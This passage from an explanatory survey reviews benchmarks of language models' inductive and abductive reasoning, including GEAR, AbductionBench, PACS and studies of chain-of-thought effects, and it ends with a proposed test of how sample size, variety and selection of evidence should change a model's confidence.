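The low scores on DEFREASING and most of those on the witness puzzles come from models that are now far out of date. Scores can also rise quickly within one model family. On ArgGYM, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 34.5 percent of the problems, while Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4 percent. ArgGYM's results include no Claude models and none of OpenAI's proprietary ones, and DeReLab's include only two configurations that reason before answering. Both programs can generate and mark new problems without human labels, so a team choosing a model can test the current candidates instead of relying on the published scores.

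## Testing generalisation and inference to explanations

A program can mark a test like DeReLab or ArgGYM because formal rules determine every answer. Generalisations and explanations are harder to mark because several can fit the same observations, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number is double the last, but with 7 if the gap grows by one each time. A test that accepts only "doubling" would mark the second rule wrong, although it also fits the sequence.

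More data can rule out some rules but still leave more than one that fits. After 1, 2, 4, an 8 would rule out gaps that grow by one each time, but it wouldn't establish doubling. The maximum number of regions made by joining points on a circle with straight lines also starts 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, but the next term is 31, so someone who has seen five terms still can't be sure that the rule is doubling. Everyday explanations have the same difficulty. In an example from *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), someone comes home to a wet floor and can't tell without more evidence whether a pipe leaked or somebody spilled water.

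### Scoring a set of hypotheses

One solution is to ask for several hypotheses and do without a stored answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, have a model write hypotheses as short programs, each different from the ones before. They score the set on three criteria:

- Consistency is the share of hypotheses that reproduce every observation.
- Generalisability is the share of a fixed set of inputs for which a consistent hypothesis makes a prediction.
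- Diversity is how much the consistent hypotheses' predictions differ. One measure, γ, is the average number of distinct predictions per input. Another, β, takes each pair of hypotheses, calculates 1 minus the share of their distinct predictions that they have in common, and averages the results.

Suppose the inputs are the first five positions in the sequence. Doubling gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and increasing the gap by one each time gives 1, 2, 4, 7, 11. Both rules cover all five positions, so each has a generalisability of 1. A table that stored only the first three numbers would score 0.6, because it covers three of the five positions. The two rules agree at three positions and differ at two, so γ is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 5, or 1.4. They share three of their seven distinct predictions, so β is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57.

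He and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 1,500 problems from four sets of puzzles. The models wrote 50,340 hypotheses, of which only 35 percent were consistent with the observations. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini did best. The researchers estimate that scoring against a stored answer would reject about 80 percent of equally plausible hypotheses.

That figure doesn't show that stored answers are useless. A hypothesis can be reasonable on the evidence shown and still be false. A test of whether a model finds the true rule can mark such a hypothesis wrong, but a test of how well the model reasons from the evidence should not.

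GEAR's main weakness is that it doesn't measure plausibility. The rule "1, 2, 4, then 77 for ever" is consistent, makes a prediction everywhere and would raise γ from 1.4 to 1.8. Similarly, adding the soup shortage to a list of causes for the slow web service could make the list more diverse. GEAR is better suited to checking whether a model can generate alternatives than to judging which of them to believe.

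He and colleagues also used the scores to train Llama 3.1 8B. Training raised its success rate on new problems from 0.4 to 6.5 percent when it could offer three hypotheses per problem. But the share of its hypotheses in a usable format also rose, from 15 to 97 percent, which could explain much of the gain.

If the possible hypotheses are few enough to list, a test can also measure how many of the valid ones a model finds. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did this for causal diagrams, block structures and gene interactions. As the number of possibilities grew, models could still write valid hypotheses, but they repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the whole set.

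### When simplicity is a fair standard

Another solution is to accept only the simplest explanation. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, generate problems about invented kinds of things, hide some of the facts, and ask a model for hypotheses that explain a set of observations. Hypotheses are weakly correct if they explain every observation, and strongly correct if they match the stored, simplest answer exactly. There is also a quality score:

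quality = average uses per hypothesis / average uses per stored hypothesis

A "use" is one appearance in the proof of an observation. The score is zero if any observation remains unexplained.

In their example, the stored answer is that Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. Each hypothesis explains three observations, so the average is 3. Suppose a model replaces the claim about rodents with "all rats are mammals", which it uses twice, and "all squirrels are mammals", which it uses once. It also adds "all cats are hairy", which it uses once. The model uses its five hypotheses 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10 times, an average of 2, so the quality is 2/3, or 0.67.

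With one missing fact and the simplest hierarchy, models generally scored above 80 percent on both kinds of accuracy. With several missing facts, adding a second level to the hierarchy reduced most models' accuracy from above 80 percent to below 50 percent. GPT-5.4 and o3 often explained nearly all the observations in small hierarchies, but they matched the stored answer less often, and their match rate fell further as the hierarchies grew. Some of the failures Sun and Saparov found are plain mistakes, such as turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats", or offering an observation as its own explanation.

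Penalising "all cats are hairy" is fair, because it adds nothing once we know that cats are mammals and all mammals are hairy. The penalty for mentioning rats and squirrels separately is harder to justify. "All rodents are mammals" implies both narrower claims and also covers beavers, which nobody observed, so it can't be more probable than the two together. It counts as simpler partly because English has a word for rodents. He et al. defend broad hypotheses because they are easier to test, which is a good reason to investigate them but not to believe them.

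Simplicity is also a fair standard when each extra assumption is improbable. In the earlier figures for the web service, releases cause 30 percent of slowdowns, and a disk happens to fail just before 0.5 percent of those. An explanation that needs both events starts with a probability of 0.15 percent, so it should have to explain something that the release alone does not. But some situations are complicated. An elderly patient with a cough and a swollen knee may well have two illnesses, and a test that demanded a single diagnosis would reward answers for matching its author's preference for simple explanations.

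Test authors can reduce this problem by telling the solver how the program generates its rules, so that the solver has evidence for favouring short ones. They can also give full credit to any hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the stored one, however long it is.

### Choosing, writing and revising explanations

AbductionBench (November 2026) combines 27 existing datasets from ten fields. Salimi and colleagues classify the tasks by whether the model picks an explanation from a list or writes its own, and by whether the evidence arrives all at once, in fixed stages, or in response to the model's questions. They tested eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

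Models were much better at picking the right explanation than at writing one. On short stories from the ART dataset, they picked the right explanation 84.5 percent of the time on average but wrote a correct one only 38.2 percent of the time. On everyday causes and effects, the figures were 82.8 and 47.5 percent. The marking may account for part of this gap, because a model judge compared each written explanation with one stored answer. If someone leaves home dry and arrives soaked, and the stored explanation is rain, the judge might reject a sensible explanation about a lawn sprinkler.

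A list of options avoids that problem, but then the test measures only whether the model can recognise the right answer. Jev, a decision system that produces no written reasoning, picked the right everyday cause 88 percent of the time. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a model can justify its choice.

One dataset tests whether models revise their explanations. The model has to name the group behind a cyberattack, and receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns. In 78.5 percent of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. The published figures imply that 326 runs began with a wrong answer, and only 7 of these ended with the right one. Some models may not have known enough about the groups, but the result is still a reason to check whether later evidence ever changes a model's first explanation.

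In the task closest to the slow web service, models investigate failures in cloud systems by choosing which tools to run. An answer counts only if it names both the faulty component and the type of fault. The best model solved 10 percent of the cases, and four of the eight solved none. However, Salimi and colleagues had turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning for all the tasks with staged evidence or questions. They also ran each of the 50 cases only once per model. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the models would do in normal use.

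For tasks that supply all the evidence at once, one model also splits the written reasoning into steps and another scores it on thirteen features. In three larger models, reasoning that led to a correct answer covered more of the observations than reasoning that did not (0.72 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1) and compared the candidate explanations more thoroughly (0.62 against 0.52). Across all eight models, the earliest warning sign was an unresolved contradiction, which was more common in failed reasoning from the first steps onwards. A reviewer can look for these contradictions without knowing the right answer.

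Hedging and backtracking halfway through also accompanied wrong answers, perhaps because difficult questions produce both.

### When people's assumptions differ

Two people can reach different conclusions from the same premises because they fill in different unstated ones. If a party invitation doesn't mention gifts, one person might assume that guests always bring one, and another that the host would have asked. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, define the "abductive probability" of a claim as the share of people whose commonsense beliefs, added to the premises, would imply it.

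Their system, PACS, estimates this share by sampling. A language model proposes assumptions one at a time until a logic solver can show that the claim is true or false. The system repeats this to build many different lines of reasoning. If six out of ten end in "bring a gift", the estimate is 0.6 and the system answers "yes".

With Llama 3.3 70B, PACS answered 88 percent of questions correctly on a version of the logic test FOLIO from which annotators had removed some obvious links, such as that a professor is a teacher. Taking the most common answer from 20 ordinary chains of thought gave 77 percent. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, the scores were much closer, at 91 percent for PACS and 90 percent for the most common answer.

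These results show that varying the assumptions can improve accuracy, but not that the estimates match what people believe. The researchers scored PACS against each dataset's stored answers, and samples from one language model are not a survey of the public. What most people would conclude may be the right standard for a question about etiquette, but not for whether a release caused a slowdown. In either case, "60 percent of the plausible assumptions support this" would be a more informative answer than "yes", because it gives the reader a reason to examine the assumptions.

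### Does step-by-step reasoning make induction worse?

*Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models could be worse than non-reasoning models at discovering rules. It tested eight models on short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that followed a mix of normal and invented rules. Most models identified more than 90 percent of the normal rules. On one invented chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o scored 55 to 65 percent, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25 percent.

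The researchers trace the failures to three sources: asking the wrong sub-question, answering a sub-question wrongly, and stopping too early or too late. They describe how an error carries over from one step to the next with this formula:

new error = (1 − w × a) × old error − w × noise

Here w is how far the model adjusts its belief at each step, and a is how well the sub-question targets what is still wrong. If w is 0.5 and a is 0.8, a step without noise leaves 60 percent of the old error. If the sub-question is misleading and a is −0.4, the error grows by 20 percent. Under the researchers' assumptions, there is a best number of steps, after which further reasoning adds more error through noise than it removes.

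In the three reasoning models whose failures were classified, between 79 and 95 percent of the failures in each game came from wrong answers to sub-questions. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits. Giving models a fixed procedure, worked examples and a limit of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) improved their scores on many of the invented rules.

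The comparison has two weaknesses. Three of the four reasoning models were small, so size could explain part of the gap, although it would not explain o3's failures. The marking also relied on GPT-4o to judge whether an answer matched one stored rule. In a poker example, the stored rule was that five consecutive primes beat three of a kind. One answer that the paper presents as an improvement was that any five primes beat three of a kind. The two rules give different results for a hand of 2, 3, 5, 7 and king (13), but such a hand might never come up in a few games.

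Later results suggest that reasoning usually helps larger models. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) gave 12 models three examples of a hidden category, such as three vertebrates when the category was "animal". The models could propose other examples and learn whether they fitted, which let them gather evidence to tell rival rules apart. GPT-5.2 Chat, a reasoning model, found 75 percent of the categories, compared with 41 percent for the best non-reasoning model. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, found only 12 and 21 percent, fewer than any non-reasoning model. As in the number game described earlier, models did better when they tried examples that their own hypothesis excluded.

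*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a task where the solver samples four buttons to find the biased one. All eight model configurations with extended reasoning became clearly more accurate as they received more evidence, by 40 percentage points on average. The gain was 29 points smaller when models were only prompted to think step by step. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, newer models showed some ability to discover the rules, but this varied by task, and they could sometimes succeed by recalling earlier examples.

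Prompting for a chain of thought still has mixed effects. In AbductionBench, it raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 13 to 68 percent on a task that involves chaining premises together, but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 77 to 65 percent on one that asks for open-ended hypotheses. The 2025 result therefore doesn't hold for reasoning models in general, but it is a good reason to test a particular model with and without the prompt.

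### Published tests of argument strength

Evaluators can compare two arguments that differ in one respect instead of choosing a single correct hypothesis. ACCoRD checks a model's answers to related questions against each other. A paired test changes the evidence for a conclusion and checks whether the model's judgement of that conclusion changes in the right direction.

In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) gave 792 pairs of arguments to 110 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The arguments varied in features such as the number and variety of their examples. One argument might start from hippos and hamsters having some property and conclude that all mammals have it, while the other might start from hippos and rhinos. In both GPT-4's and people's judgements, additional examples of the same kind usually strengthened a generalisation.

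GPT-4 had more trouble when an extra example should weaken the argument. If flies have a property, bees might have it too. If orangutans also have it, that suggests the property has nothing to do with being an insect, so bees may be less likely to share it. People preferred the argument without the extra example in two of the three subject areas, but GPT-4 preferred the one with it in all three. This was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so current models may behave differently, but the problem is still worth testing for.

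Human judgments are not a reliable standard for how much varied examples should strengthen a generalisation. In six comparisons, people never significantly preferred the more varied examples, and in two they significantly preferred the less varied ones. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* suggests that this may be because the value of variety depends on how people think the examples were chosen. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes an experiment in which learners saw the same examples of a new word but tended to generalise differently depending on whether the person who chose the examples knew what the word meant.

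Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, require an AI model's confidence to match its chance of answering correctly with whatever evidence it has. This is stricter than requiring confidence to move in the right direction. They trained four models to meet this standard on medical diagnosis and on questions that require several facts. Training reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, by up to 60 percent. The models' confidence also came to depend on which evidence was present, not only on how much.

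### A proposed test of size, variety and selection

This proposed test extends these methods to justifications. Suppose an AI system predicts that rolling back a faulty release will restore speed, and cites ten past cases in which a rollback did so. One version of the evidence adds that an engineer picked the ten cases at random from the company's records, and the other that the engineer picked them because the rollback had worked. The model estimates the probability that the next rollback will succeed.

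If every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely beforehand, ten successes in ten random cases give a probability of (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92 percent, that the next rollback will work. Ten cases picked for their success would look the same whether rollbacks usually work or usually fail, so they leave the probability close to 50 percent. A different starting assumption would change these numbers, but the random cases should still justify more confidence than the picked ones.

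Similar pairs can test the other two features:

| What changes | Weaker evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Two random cases, both successful: 75 percent | Ten random cases, all successful: 92 percent |
| Variety | Ten cases from one service: 67 percent | One case from each of ten services: 92 percent |
| Selection | Ten cases picked because they succeeded: about 50 percent | Ten random cases, all successful: 92 percent |

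The figures for variety assume that the next rollback is on a different service and that rollbacks on any one service either always work or always fail. Ten cases from one service then count as a single observation, which gives (1 + 1) / (1 + 2). If the question is about that same service, its ten cases are the stronger evidence. The test author therefore has to specify what the conclusion covers before deciding which way confidence should move.

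Testers should give the model each version several times, in separate conversations, and pass a pair only if the average confidence changes by more than it usually varies between runs. Some pairs should differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the engineer's name, and confidence should then stay the same. In others, the version with stronger evidence should be shorter, so that a model can't pass by trusting longer texts.

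A third version of the evidence could leave out how the engineer picked the ten cases, as real justifications often do. Suppose that, before seeing the results, we think the engineer is equally likely to have picked cases at random or picked only successes. A perfect record is eleven times as probable if the engineer picked only successes, so the chance that the next rollback works is about 53 percent. A good answer would include a figure well below 92 percent and a question about how the ten cases were picked.
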